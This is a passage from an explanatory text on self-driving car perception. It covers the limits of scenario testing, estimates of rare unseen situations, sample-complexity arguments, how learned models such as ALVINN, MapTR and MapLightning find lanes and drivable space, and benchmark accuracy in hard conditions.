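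Tests that cover every pair of conditions can still miss combinations of three. The five tests above include only 20 of the 32 possible triples. They omit pale concrete in dry daylight, where white paint can be hardest to see. Kuhn and colleagues warn that testing pairs alone may miss 10% to 40% of faults, or more.

The evidence also comes from ordinary software rather than perception. In Kuhn and colleagues' example, a program fails whenever pressure is below 10 and volume is above 300, so one test with such values exposes the fault. But a category such as "worn paint on concrete" contains countless different images, and MIT's filter could accept one worn line and reject another that was only slightly fainter. Passing one test in a category therefore shows much less about a lane finder than about a database.

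Kuhn and colleagues themselves list two practical limits, which also apply to roads. Testers must reduce continuous quantities to a few values, and they must know the correct answer for every test, which for a lane finder means establishing where the lanes really are.

### Exceptions that interact

An engineer could add the colour rule that VaMP lacked to a lane finder like MIT's, so that it follows yellow lines where they conflict with white ones. MIT's software already deleted lines that pointed towards the sun, because they were probably lens flare. Where roadworks lead traffic across to the other carriageway, the yellow line may bend towards a low sun while the old white line continues in another direction. The flare rule would then delete the valid yellow line and leave the invalid white one.

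Both rules are sensible on their own. The engineer could exempt yellow lines from the flare rule, but flare from a low sun can be yellow too. A system with 100 rules has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. Most of these combinations never conflict, but engineers have to find the ones that do, and each repair adds another rule.

A covering array could expose this conflict if the tester had listed both the sun's direction and temporary lines that leave the old lane. It cannot vary a factor missing from the list, as lane width and slope were for the MIT team.

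Standard lists of scenario factors help but do not solve the problem. ISO 21448, a safety standard for hazards caused by a system's limitations rather than by broken parts, includes one. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) calls that list a starting point and notes that the standard recommends exploratory analysis where engineers do not sufficiently understand how the system interacts with its surroundings.

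Layer 1 is the layer most likely to be listed completely, because a city has a finite number of permanent roads. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) points out that randomly chosen routes are unlikely to cover roundabouts well. It describes methods that instead pick out the junctions on an HD map and sort them by how their roads connect. A company that operates in one city could inspect every type of junction there in advance, but it could not do the same for future roadworks.

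*Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) shows how fast the other layers add to the list. The study divided simulated drives into 113,767 segments and sorted them into classes. When the classes described only the first two layers, the first 12,233 segments covered all of them. Under the full classification, 3,702 classes remained unseen at the end, not counting any situations outside the categories the researchers had defined.

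### Estimating what is still unseen

The drives in the same study fell into 175 classes when classified by road, infrastructure and traffic together. Fifteen classes accounted for about three quarters of the segments and the other 160 for the rest, a pattern researchers call a long tail. The drives were simulated, so the exact shares depend on the simulator, but with data from real roads, too, it is unclear how many rare classes are missing.

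It may seem impossible to estimate how often something new will appear, but a method from wartime codebreaking does this. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) explains the difficulty it addresses. If an analyst takes each kind's share of the observations as its probability, the shares add up to 100% and leave nothing for kinds that have not appeared yet. Alan Turing and I. J. Good found that the number of kinds seen exactly once supplies the missing share:

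$$P(\text{next scene is of a new kind}) \approx \frac{f_1}{n}$$

Here $f_1$ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and $n$ is the number of observations. If we remove one scene at random from the log, its kind is absent from the rest only if it had appeared exactly once, and the chance of picking such a scene is $f_1/n$. The next scene to arrive is in much the same position as the one removed, so the chance that its kind is new is about $f_1/n$.

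If a car logs 10,000 scenes and 40 kinds appear only once, the chance that the next scene is of a new kind is about 0.4%, or one in 250. If the log grows to 100,000 scenes and only 5 kinds now appear once, the chance has fallen to about one in 20,000, and the list of kinds is nearly complete for practical purposes. If 300 kinds appear once instead, the chance is still about one in 333, so ten times as much driving has barely reduced it. *STADS* (2018) uses the same reasoning to estimate the chance that the next software test will reveal something new.

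The estimate assumes that the scenes are independent and come from the same mix of roads the car will meet later. Video frames are far from independent. A camera that takes ten images a second may photograph a strange junction 50 times in one visit, so that kind of junction no longer counts as seen once. An engineer should count visits rather than images, and restart the count when the car moves to a new city.

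The answer also depends on what counts as a kind of scene. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows this with data from wearable motion sensors. The study sorted about 1,500 recordings into 14 activities, then added the tilt of the sensor and the intensity of movement, which raised the number of categories to 44 and then to 78. As the categories became finer, a larger share of the data fell into poorly covered ones. With a still finer division, about 95% of the probability lay in categories with fewer than five examples. Road scenes would behave the same way, so a claim that a fleet has "seen everything" means little unless it specifies the categories used.

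*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) calculates how rare a category could be and still be missing from the data. If a category makes up one scene in 10,000, the chance of missing it in 30,000 independent scenes is $(1-0.0001)^{30000}$, or about 5%. Collecting every category at least once takes more scenes. Such a calculation can support a claim that a dataset includes all categories above a chosen frequency, but rarer ones may still be missing.

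### Surprises and the curse of rarity

Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, has shown why the shape of the tail matters for engineers who improve a system by driving it and fixing the failures they find. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman (2018) imagines a car that meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles and compares two scenarios after a billion miles of testing.

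In one world, there are 100 kinds of surprise, and each occurs once every 100 million miles. During testing, the car encounters each kind about ten times, and with luck the engineers fix them all. In the other world, there are 100,000 kinds, and each occurs once every 100 billion miles. Testing reveals only 1% of them, so even if the engineers fix every kind they have seen, the average distance between surprises rises from 1 million miles to just 1.01 million.

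The test cars record about 1,000 surprises in both worlds, but the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next one is a new kind differs between them. If there are 100 kinds, almost none appears exactly once, so the next surprise will almost certainly be familiar. If there are 100,000, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises are the only ones of their kind, so the chance that the next is new is about 99%.

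Koopman suggested the heavy tail as a possibility but did not measure it. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman also wrote that engineers could make progress by generalising from the data to whole classes of unusual situation. A fix that handles 1,000 related surprises is far more useful than one that handles a single case. The clothoid is appealing for the same reason. In a later article, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman looks to remote assistance, in which a person helps the car from a distance, but says that the industry must get serious about how well it works. Remote assistance can help only if the car detects that it needs help.

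In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2024) dispute the emphasis on the tail. They argue that the shape of the distribution is "not essential" and that the main difficulty is the rarity of dangerous events in a complex environment. A preprint of the article, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), distinguishes this from the better-known "curse of dimensionality", in which the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of variables, as in the count of 9.8 million combinations. Liu and Feng credit deep learning with great progress on high-dimensional problems, but consider rarity a different obstacle.

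Their argument concerns how networks train. At each step, the software estimates from a batch of examples how to adjust the network's numbers, an estimate called the gradient. If only one example in a million contains useful information about danger, most batches contain none, and random variation in the other examples swamps the signal. Liu and Feng prove that, under certain assumptions,

$$\sigma^2_{\text{all}} \geq 10^{r}\,\sigma^2_{\text{rare}}, \qquad r = -\log_{10} p$$

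where $p$ is the share of rare but critical examples, $\sigma^2_{\text{all}}$ is the variance of the usual gradient estimate and $\sigma^2_{\text{rare}}$ is the variance of one that uses only the critical examples. If $p$ is one in a million, $r$ is 6 and the usual estimate has at least a million times the variance. They add that ordinary and critical examples in driving often differ in number by a factor of more than a million, while existing methods for unbalanced data usually cope with less than a thousand.

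The proof assumes that ordinary examples contribute nothing to the gradient on average, and that the typical size of an example's contribution does not depend on whether the example is critical. Liu and Feng say that neither assumption has to hold exactly. The first fits their own example well, where they train simulated traffic to provoke a car under test. It fits road perception less well, because a network that has learned from many kerbs in daylight has probably learned something useful about a kerb at dusk. The theorem is therefore weaker evidence about lane detection than about learning from near-crashes.

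The shape of the tail still matters, too. In Koopman's two worlds, surprises occur at the same rate, but repairs succeed in one and achieve almost nothing in the other. Pal and colleagues, writing two years after Liu and Feng, again treat the long tail as central. Events are harder to learn from when they are rare, and how much learning from one event helps depends on how many different kinds there are.

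Liu and Feng propose collecting or generating more rare examples and building models that generalise and reason better. They also propose reducing the number of dangerous situations, for instance by combining learned models with hand-built ones. They point out that people learn to drive in under 100 hours, so a learner that can reason about what it has not seen may not need millions of rare examples.

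### The same gaps in training data

Engineers who write rules have to anticipate the combinations, but their number is also a problem for learned perception, because a team that trains a network has to collect examples of them. TuSimple's 6,408 images would cover less than 0.07% of the 9.8 million combinations even if each image showed a different one. The actual share is much smaller because all the images show motorways.

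Like a rule, a network can handle new combinations of conditions. If it has learned what kerbs look like in many kinds of light, it may recognise one in a new mixture of shadow and rain. But engineers have to measure the limits of that ability, for example by testing the network in a city absent from its training data, whereas they can read a 3.66 m lane width directly in a program.

An average score can hide the weak regions. Pal and colleagues divide a model's accuracy into two parts:

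$$A = (1-B)\,A_{\text{supported}} + B\,A_{\text{blind}}$$

where $B$ is the share of real situations for which the training data contain too few examples. Suppose a model is right 99.9% of the time in well-covered scenes and 90% of the time in the rest, and that poorly covered scenes make up 5% of driving. Its overall accuracy is 99.4%, which sounds good, but the 5% of scenes produce 84% of its errors. The formula applies equally to a hand-coded system, if $B$ is taken as the share of scenes its designers did not consider.

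### Training in stages or end to end

How a team divides the task may also affect how much data it needs. In end-to-end training, one network learns to turn sensor data directly into steering and speed, while the staged approach uses separate modules to find lanes, find vehicles and choose a manoeuvre. In *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (2016), Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, which makes camera-based driver assistance, argue that end-to-end training can need exponentially more examples than the staged approach when the required failure rate is extremely low.

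They start with validation. To tell whether a system fails once or twice in a million cases, a tester needs on the order of a million cases, because with far fewer there may be no failures to count. In general, validating a failure rate of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ examples, and they expect training to take several orders of magnitude more.

Stages can reduce this if an accident requires several things to go wrong together. In Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's example, the car must overlook another vehicle, and that vehicle must also be in a dangerous position. For road geometry, a car might cross a road edge only if the camera misses the edge, the lidar misses it too and the map has it in the wrong place. If the $T$ events are nearly independent, the chance that all of them happen is at most

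$$P(\text{failure}) \leq c^T \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(z_t)$$

where $P(z_t)$ is the chance of each event and $c$ measures how far they are from independent, with $c=1$ for full independence. With three events of one in a million each and $c = 1.1$, the bound is about $1.3 \times 10^{-18}$. Their formula implies that about 16 million examples without an error at any stage would support that bound with 95% confidence. Testing the whole system directly would take on the order of $10^{18}$ examples.

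Almost all of this saving comes from failures being nearly independent, but a single change in the road scene can cause several failures at once. Snow can hide the paint from the camera and bury the kerb that the lidar would have measured. Roadworks can change the markings and make the map wrong on the same day. Suppose the camera and the lidar each miss an edge once in a million times, but the lidar also misses it in one of every hundred cases where the camera does. The chance that both fail is then one in 100 million, compared with one in a trillion if the failures were independent, so $c$ is 10,000.

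The argument also assumes that the car almost never fails when every module has worked correctly. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua compare such failures to a tyre suddenly bursting, but an unlisted kind of road could cause such a failure far more easily. If a lane module correctly detects the old white lines and no module decides which lines are valid, the car follows the wrong lane even though every part works as designed.

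Later theory shows that whether learning in stages takes less data than end-to-end learning depends on the task. These papers study how the number of examples needed grows with the number of steps in models that build an answer step by step, not in cars. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) restates a result that a learner trained only on final answers can, in the worst case, need examples in proportion to the number of steps, which is much slower than exponential growth. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs a case in which the final answer is trivial to learn although the individual steps are hard. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) describes the growth rates that are possible between such extremes.

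Dividing a driving system into stages can reduce the training data it needs, but that is not a reason to hand-code the stages. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua allow each module to be either trained or engineered, depending on which works better in practice.

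## How does a learned model find lanes and drivable space?

A neural network turns its input into an output through layers of weighted sums, and training sets the weights. ALVINN, a network Dean Pomerleau built at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1980s, is small enough to describe in full. Its successors have millions of weights and output lane lines or entire local maps, but are trained in much the same way.

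### ALVINN, a network with 29 hidden units

The network in *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1988) took 1,217 numbers as input: 960 from a camera image of only 30 by 32 pixels, 256 from a laser range finder, and one that recorded whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image. Pomerleau used only the blue part of the colour signal, where the road stood out most.

Between the inputs and the outputs sit 29 hidden units. Each one multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function:

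$$h_j = f\left(\sum_{i=1}^{1217} w_{ij}\,x_i + b_j\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is an input, $w_{ij}$ is its weight for hidden unit $j$, $b_j$ is a constant and $f$ maps the sum to a fixed range. The 46 output units apply the same formula to the 29 hidden values. The first layer has 35,293 weights and the second has 1,334.

Forty-five of the outputs represented steering directions from sharp left to sharp right, and the van took the direction with the highest value. The remaining output indicated whether the road was lighter or darker than its surroundings, for use with the next image. During training, the correct direction was the curve that would bring the van to the middle of the road 7 m ahead. Pomerleau set the target for that direction to 1.00, for its neighbours to 0.89, and for the next three on each side to 0.61, 0.32 and 0.10, so choosing a direction close to the correct one produced a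 smaller error than choosing one far from it.

The training method, backpropagation, works backwards from the error at the outputs to find how much each weight contributed, then changes each weight slightly to reduce the error. Pomerleau trained the network on 1,200 simulated road images, going through the full set 40 times. He used simulated images because real ones would have been hard to collect in enough variety, and moving the camera would have meant collecting them all again. On new simulated images, the trained network came within two steering units of the right answer about 90% of the time.

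One of the network's inputs indicated whether the road was lighter than its surroundings in the previous image. This rarely changes from one image to the next, so the network could have learned to copy the input straight to the output without using the picture. Pomerleau prevented this by giving that input random values early in training.

On a real road, ALVINN steered the university's test van along a 400 m path through a wooded part of the campus, in sunny autumn weather, at half a metre per second. A hand-coded road follower from the same university had driven the same course with similar accuracy at twice the speed, but it ran on a faster computer, so the speeds are a poor comparison of the two methods. ALVINN's training took half an hour, whereas the university's other groups had spent many months developing and tuning their programs to reach a similar level. But the half hour excludes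 the work of building the road simulator, which drew on much of what a programmer knows about roads. The test also covered only one path in good weather, and Pomerleau wanted far more testing before drawing firm conclusions.

The trained weights show which features the network had learned to detect. When all the training roads had the same width, most hidden units became templates for a whole road in one to three positions. When the widths varied, typical units responded to a single road edge instead. As Pomerleau put it, "the data, not the programmer, determines the salient image features". The network had also learned to rely very little on the range finder, since replacing its readings with a constant image of empty ground did not noticeably affect the driving.

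At a fork, ALVINN's steering output could have two peaks, one for each branch, and the steering often swung between them. Engineers also cannot tell from a steering direction where the network has placed the road edges. Most later models therefore output the road's geometry instead.

### Labels from the car's own lasers

A simulator can supply the correct label for every image it draws, but real images need another source of labels. Stanley, the Stanford car that won DARPA's desert race in 2005, generated labels as it drove. Dahlkamp, Kaehler and colleagues (2006), in *Self-supervised Monocular Road Detection in Desert Terrain*, explain that limited power restricted the car's lasers to the ground just ahead. This short range also limited its speed, because a car that brakes at 3 m/s² from 15 m/s (54 km/h) needs 37.5 m to stop, and its sensors have to confirm that at least that much ground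 ahead is clear.

The software used the lasers and the car's estimated position to identify a nearby patch of drivable ground. It then found the same patch in the camera image, built a model of its appearance and looked for matching ground farther away. It sent the result to the path planner as a map of drivable areas.

A very simple appearance model could store the average brightness of the nearby patch and its standard deviation. Suppose these are 120 and 10. A distant pixel with a brightness of 128 is less than one standard deviation from the average and probably shows the same surface, while one at 170 is five standard deviations away and probably does not. Because the car builds the model from the ground in front of it, nobody has to specify the colour of a desert road in advance. However, the model can miss good road that looks different further on. If gravel gives way to asphalt 40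 m ahead, the asphalt will not match until the lasers reach it.

Dahlkamp and colleagues concluded from the race logs that Stanley could not have driven fast enough to win without the camera method. *Map-supervised road detection* applies the same idea but gets its labels from OpenStreetMap, a public map. It combines the map with the car's position and the camera's geometry to mark the road in each image, then trains a network on the marked images. This saves human labelling, but an error in the map or the position becomes an error in the label.

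### Labelling pixels

The most direct way to find a lane line or road surface is segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. MIT's lane finder detected paint with a filter whose numbers engineers had chosen. A convolutional network also slides small filters over the image, but it uses many of them and learns their numbers during training. Its later layers combine the responses of earlier ones into larger patterns.

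For each pixel, the network outputs a probability for each class. A common measure of the error, or loss, is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives the correct class. The loss is 0.22 for a probability of 0.8, 0.69 for 0.5 and 2.3 for 0.1, so confident mistakes produce the largest loss.

Segmentation suits broad surfaces better than thin lines. He and colleagues report that even strong general-purpose segmentation networks did poorly on lanes, partly because lane lines are long and narrow and partly because traffic often hides them. Researchers responded by adding layers that pass information step by step across the image, so that a visible stretch of line can help the network fill in a hidden one.

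A mask of lane pixels also does not separate one line from the next. Some models give each line its own class, such as "first to the left" or "first to the right". The designers then have to set a maximum number of lines, and the classes become ambiguous during a lane change because the line the car crosses moves from one class to another. Other models label all lane pixels alike and group them into lines afterwards, which is more flexible but slower. In either case, further software has to pick the strongest pixel at regular heights and fit a curve through those pixels.

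Another design needs less computation because it divides the image into a coarse grid and predicts which cell each line passes through in each row. An image of 1,280 by 720 pixels has 921,600 positions to classify, while a grid of 72 rows and 100 columns has 7,200. If the network gives cells 40, 41 and 42 in a row probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the software places the line at their weighted average, 41.2. The design works badly for nearly horizontal lines, since one line can fill many cells of the same row. A later version also searches by column.

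### Predicting a curve

A network can also output the curve of a lane line directly, without a mask. Some models start from a large set of preset lines and predict the sideways distance from each one to the real line at regular heights in the image. Several preset lines often match the same painted line, so many of these models need an extra step to remove duplicates.

Others predict the coefficients of an equation such as

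$$x = ay^3 + by^2 + cy + d$$

where $y$ is the height in the image and $x$ is the sideways position. This resembles the road formula that Dickmanns used, except that a network supplies the coefficients in one step and no Kalman filter corrects them. They are hard to learn. At $y = 400$ pixels, an error of one millionth in $a$ moves the line by 64 pixels, while the same error in $d$ has no visible effect.

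He and colleagues describe a more robust alternative, the cubic Bézier curve, which four control points define:

$$B(t) = (1-t)^3P_0 + 3(1-t)^2t\,P_1 + 3(1-t)t^2P_2 + t^3P_3$$

The curve goes from $P_0$ to $P_3$ as $t$ increases from 0 to 1. The four multipliers always add up to 1, so moving a control point by 10 pixels never moves any part of the curve by more than 10 pixels. An error in the output therefore causes an error of similar or smaller size on the road. For shapes too complicated for one cubic curve, the mapping model BeMapNet joins several Bézier curves end to end, according to *Learning Global Representation from Queries for Vectorized HD Map Construction* (2025).

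### Lifting the image into a bird's-eye view

These curves are all in image coordinates, but the car needs their positions in metres. MIT's software converted them by assuming the ground was flat, which failed on the uphill highway. A network can instead learn to estimate the distance to what each part of the image shows.

*Lift, Splat, Shoot* (2020) introduced a widely used way to do this. For each pixel of a reduced image, the network outputs a list of numbers that describe what is there, called a feature, and a probability for each of many possible distances. The software then places a copy of the feature at every distance, scaled by its probability:

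$$F(d) = P(d)\,F_{\text{pixel}}$$

*Camera-Only Bird's Eye View Perception* (2025) uses 60 distances between 1 and 60 m. Suppose a pixel shows a kerb, and one of its feature numbers is 10. If the network assigns probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to distances of 20, 21 and 22 m, the software puts 7, 2 and 1 at those distances. If nothing in the image indicates the distance, the network can give all 60 equal probability, which spreads the kerb's features thinly along the whole line of sight.

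Finally, the software adds up the features that fall into each cell of a top-down grid. When two cameras see the same piece of kerb, their features go into the same cell, so a line can continue from one camera's view into another's without a separate joining step.

The model learns to estimate distances from training, but the software also needs the camera's calibration, which is not learned, to turn a pixel and a distance into a position. The calibration consists of the camera's focal length, mounting position and angle, and an error in it puts every feature in the wrong place. Learned distances may still be wrong on hills, because a network trained almost entirely on flat streets may have learned to estimate distances as if the ground were flat too.

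### From a grid to a vector map

HDMapNet needed hand-coded procedures to turn its grid into separate lines. Two later models, VectorMapNet and MapTR, output each line directly as an ordered list of points, called a polyline.

They do this with queries. A query is a learned list of numbers that serves as an empty slot for one map element. It collects information from the grid through attention, an operation that scores how relevant each cell is to the query and turns the scores into weights:

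$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Three cells with scores of 2, 1 and 0 receive weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The query then takes the weighted average of the cells' features. To save time, many models restrict this to a few sampled places near where the line seems to be. After several rounds, the network turns each query into a class and a set of points.

*MapLightning* (Zheng, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 queries, each with 20 points, and six rounds. The network outputs each point as two numbers between 0 and 1, which the software converts into metres. Most roads have far fewer than 50 elements nearby, so the network also has to learn to mark unused queries as empty.

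### Matching two predicted lines to two labelled ones

Training needs to compare each prediction with the right label, but the slots have no fixed order, and nothing says in advance which slot should hold which line. The software therefore searches for the pairing with the lowest total cost:

$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_{\pi}\sum_i C(\text{prediction}_{\pi(i)},\ \text{label}_i)$$

The pairing $\pi$ assigns a different prediction to each label, and the cost $C$ is higher when the class is wrong or the points are far apart. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method, finds the best pairing without trying every possible one.

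Take a road with two labelled lane dividers running straight ahead, line A at 0 m and line B 3 m to its right. The network predicts two lines, P at 1 m to the right of A and Q at 1.5 m to the left of A. Each line has only two points here, and the predicted points are the right distance ahead. The position costs, adding up both points, are:

| | Line A | Line B |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction P | 2 m | 4 m |
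| Prediction Q | 3 m | 9 m |

P is closest to A, but pairing them would leave Q with B, for a total of 11 m. Pairing P with B and Q with A gives a total of 7 m, so the algorithm uses that pairing. Class doesn't affect the result, because both labels are dividers.

With the pairs fixed, the software calculates the loss that training will reduce. Zheng and colleagues give its three parts these weights:

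$$L = 2L_{\text{class}} + 5L_{\text{points}} + 0.005L_{\text{direction}}$$

In a simplified version, let the class loss be $-\ln p$ and measure the point errors as fractions of the map's 30 m width. If P has a 0.8 probability of being a divider and Q has 0.5, the class loss is 0.22 + 0.69 = 0.92. The point loss is 7/30 = 0.23. The direction loss discourages zigzags by comparing the directions of the segments between points. It is zero here because all the lines are parallel. The total is 2 × 0.92 + 5 × 0.23, or about 3.0. The next adjustment of the weights will tend to move both predictions to the right and raise their probabilities.

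Comparing points in order can also give a perfect prediction a large error, because a divider is the same line whichever end its points are listed from. MapTR therefore accepts any order that describes the same shape. A line of 20 points has two such orders, and a closed outline of 20 points, such as a pedestrian crossing, has 40, because it can start at any point and run in either direction.

Researchers disagree about why accepting several point orders for the same shape helps. *MapTR* credits it with making training more stable. *MapNeXt* (2024) argues that its main effect is to supply more training signal, because each label in effect appears several times, and notes that MapTR's code did not use all the possible orders anyway. The signal is certainly thin, since in a scene with two lines only two of the 50 queries learn anything about shape. *MapTRv2* (2023) adds a second set of queries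 during training and lets several of them match the same label. Zheng and colleagues' version has 300 extra queries and repeats each label six times, so two lines provide 12 more examples. *MapTRv2* also trains the network on two older tasks, labeling pixels and estimating distances.

### Lane topology

Even perfect polylines do not tell the car which lane leads where. Models of lane topology usually represent the road as a graph, in which each lane is a node and each permitted connection is an arrow. If lane 1 splits into lanes 2 and 3, and lane 4 carries oncoming traffic, the graph is equivalent to the table

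$$A = \begin{bmatrix} 0&1&1&0\\ 0&0&0&0\\ 0&0&0&0\\ 0&0&0&0 \end{bmatrix}$$

where a 1 in row $i$ and column $j$ means that a car can drive from the end of lane $i$ into lane $j$. The two 1s in the top row represent a fork as two valid choices, which ALVINN's single steering direction could not do.

Some of the models that Zhao and colleagues survey detect the lanes first and then use a small network to score each possible connection between them. Others predict whole paths through the scene, or generate the lane graph one node and connection at a time. Scoring pairs is simple, but the number of pairs grows quickly. With 20 lanes there are 380 ordered pairs, so a network that classifies 99% of them correctly still makes about four mistakes, and one false connection can be enough to send a car into an oncoming lane.

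At unpainted junctions, some methods use the routes of other vehicles to infer how the lanes connect. This helps where there is traffic to observe, but it cannot reveal a legal turn that no observed vehicle has made.

### Occupancy grids

All the models described so far depend on a list of classes, but a road can contain things that are not on the list. An occupancy grid divides the space around the car into cells and estimates whether each one is free or filled, without identifying what fills it. It can therefore represent a mattress that has fallen off a lorry, even if no one labelled mattresses in the training data.

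The network's input can be bird's-eye-view camera features, lidar data or radar data. Zhao and colleagues describe models that learn to predict road layout the camera cannot see, such as the road behind a parked car. Lidar can also supply some of the training labels, as Stanley's lasers did in the desert, because its distance measurements help separate flat ground from obstacles.

A planner can use an occupancy grid directly by keeping its path within the free cells. But not all free space is drivable. A flat lawn and an empty oncoming lane are both free, but neither is a legal place to drive. A kerb may be too low to mark a cell as occupied but still high enough to damage a wheel. Occupancy therefore works best alongside a model of road edges and lanes. Occupancy predictions are also uncertain where cautious driving matters most. A cell hidden behind a lorry may be empty or contain a pedestrian,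 and the network can only learn from training which is more common.

### Learning the camera geometry as well

Zheng and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon, where ALVINN was developed, removed the top-down grid altogether. On nuScenes, a public dataset recorded with six cameras, a typical model divides the standard 60 by 30 m area into 20,000 cells, each equal in area to a 30 cm square. Map elements occupy only 4.27% of the total area, equivalent to about 850 cells.

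MapLightning replaces the cells with 1,200 tokens, each a list of numbers that represents part of a scene. These tokens have no fixed position on the ground. There are 50 for each of the six cameras at each of four moments, the present and three earlier ones.

An ordinary image network turns the camera pictures into many more tokens, one for each small area of each picture. The software adds learned numbers to each of these tokens to mark its row, column, camera and moment. It then puts the image tokens and the 1,200 map tokens into a single list and applies four layers of self-attention, in which every token can take in information from every other. Afterwards it discards the image tokens, and the 50 queries gather information from the map tokens alone.

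Much of the benefit seems to come from letting the image tokens exchange information. When the map tokens could only collect information from fixed image tokens, accuracy with a standard image network was slightly below that of a grid-based model. With self-attention among the image tokens, it was higher. Zheng and colleagues show an example in which an image token on a lane divider draws most strongly on other parts of the same divider and on the parallel one across the lane. The new stage takes 1.7 milliseconds, compared with 11.6 for the grid, though the image network takes 42.4 in both cases.

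The software doesn't use the cameras' focal lengths, positions or angles at any point in this process, so the network has to learn, from examples, where each part of each picture lies on the ground. For a level camera 1.5 m above a flat road, with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a point 50 m ahead appears $1000 \times 1.5/50 = 30$ pixels below the centre of the image, and a point 25 m ahead appears 60 pixels below it. Earlier systems calculated this relationship, but MapLightning has to fit it for six cameras at once.

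Zheng and colleagues call the model robust to calibration errors. Its accuracy did not change when they added random errors to the recorded positions and angles of the cameras, because it never uses those numbers. A grid-based model given the same errors lost more than half its nuScenes score in the worst cases. The test shows that a wrong calibration file does not harm the model, which is useful, but it does not show what happens when the camera itself moves.

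If a knock tilts the camera up by one degree, the point 50 m ahead appears about 47 pixels below the centre of the image instead of 30. A model that has learned the old geometry would tend to place that point about 32 m ahead. An engineer could correct a grid-based system by measuring the new angle and entering it. MapLightning has no setting for the angle, so it would probably need new training examples. It might also need them for a car with differently mounted cameras. ALVINN's developer faced the same problem in 1988 and solved it by redrawing the simulated roads.

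### What people still fix by hand

A model that learns even its camera geometry still works within limits that its designers chose:

| Choice | Setting in MapLightning | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | Road boundaries, lane dividers and pedestrian crossings | A row of cones has no class of its own |
| Format | 20 points per element | Evenly spaced along 60 m, the points are about 3.2 m apart |
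| Number of elements | At most 50 | A 51st line has no slot |
| Range | 60 by 30 m | The map ends 30 m ahead of the car |
| Memory | Four moments, half a second apart | A line last visible two seconds ago is lost |

The format limits accuracy especially on tight corners. Straight segments 3.2 m long cut about 12 cm inside a curve with a radius of 10 m, even when every point is exactly right. More points would reduce the error but require more computing. More capacity does not always help, however. MapLightning did slightly worse with 1,500 map tokens than with 1,200.

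People also decide what counts as a right answer. If they label only a road's permanent lines, the network is trained to ignore temporary ones, and it could have the same trouble with yellow paint that VaMP had, even if it can distinguish colours. When labels are generated automatically, whoever designed the labelling method makes that decision.

The loss involves similar judgements. Its three weights determine how much a wrong class matters compared with a misplaced point. The point term simply adds up distances, so an error of half a metre counts the same 5 m ahead as 30 m ahead, and the same towards oncoming traffic as towards an empty verge. Engineers who consider some of these errors more dangerous have to change the loss to weight them more heavily.

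## How accurate are these systems, on familiar roads and on new ones?

Researchers rarely compare hand-coded and learned perception under fair conditions, with the same car, road and weather. They mostly compare learned models with each other on public datasets, and many of the highest scores come from streets that also appear in the training data.

### A contest in a car park

Khalfin, Volgren and colleagues (2024), in *Developing, Analyzing, and Evaluating Vehicular Lane Keeping Algorithms*, compared two lane-keeping systems on a small electric vehicle in a university car park in Michigan. The course was a painted two-lane loop with tight corners, potholes and thin, fading lines that were easier or harder to see depending on the weather and time of day. Each run ended after five laps or at the first error.

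One system was a hybrid in which a trained network marked the pixels that belonged to lane lines and hand-written code used them to steer. The code found the lines with the Hough transform, in which each marked pixel votes for every straight line that could pass through it and the lines with the most votes are kept. It then dropped any line shorter than 70 pixels, sorted the others into left and right, and steered towards the point midway between them. The other system was a single network that turned each image into a steering angle, as ALVINN had. To prepare it for other conditions, the team trained it on each recorded image and nine altered copies.

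The hybrid completed five laps in both lanes, while the single network failed on the inner lane. The hybrid's success can't be credited to hand-coding alone, because it used a trained network to find the paint. The team's first version was entirely hand-coded. It converted each image to black and white, adjusting the brightness threshold until the share of white pixels fell within set bounds. This version failed in bad weather and changing light, so the team replaced the thresholding with the trained network and kept the geometry hand-coded.

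The evidence is limited. A system that fails on one lap in four could still complete ten laps without a failure. The team did not test at night, does not know how either system would perform elsewhere, and gives no results for the human driver it had planned to include. The test does suggest that the hand-coded part fails first at recognising paint, the same step at which tree shadows caused MIT's car to fail.

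### Lane detection at night and in glare

Lane benchmarks have far larger samples, but their leading entries are all learned systems. CULane's test set has 34,680 images, and its difficult categories include crowded roads, bends, shadows and missing lines. *DiffusionLane* (2025) reports a best F1 score of 81.3 on this test set. If precision and recall are equal, the model misses about one in five labelled lines, and about one in five of the lines it predicts are wrong.

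Scores in some conditions are lower than the average. *PoseDriver* (2026) gives a similar breakdown for OpenLane, and *LIE* (Mazumder and Flohr, 2026) gives one for a model that draws local maps from lidar alone. The three tests use different measures, so only scores in the same row of this table are comparable.

| Model and test | Overall | Night | Another hard condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DiffusionLane* on CULane, F1 | 81.2 | 76.8 | 74.8 in dazzling light |
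| *PoseDriver* on OpenLane, F1 | 63.6 | 61.0 | 58.3 in extreme weather |
| *LIE* on nuScenes, mean IoU | 58.0 | 48.6 | 49.1 in rain |

The last row is odd, since lidar supplies its own light and darkness should hardly affect it. Mazumder and Flohr found that all the night scenes, and several of the rainy ones, came from a single residential neighbourhood full of driveways. The labels there mark a driveway as a closed road edge but the entrance to an underground car park as road, although the two look alike in the lidar data. The "night" score therefore partly reflects that neighbourhood and its labels.

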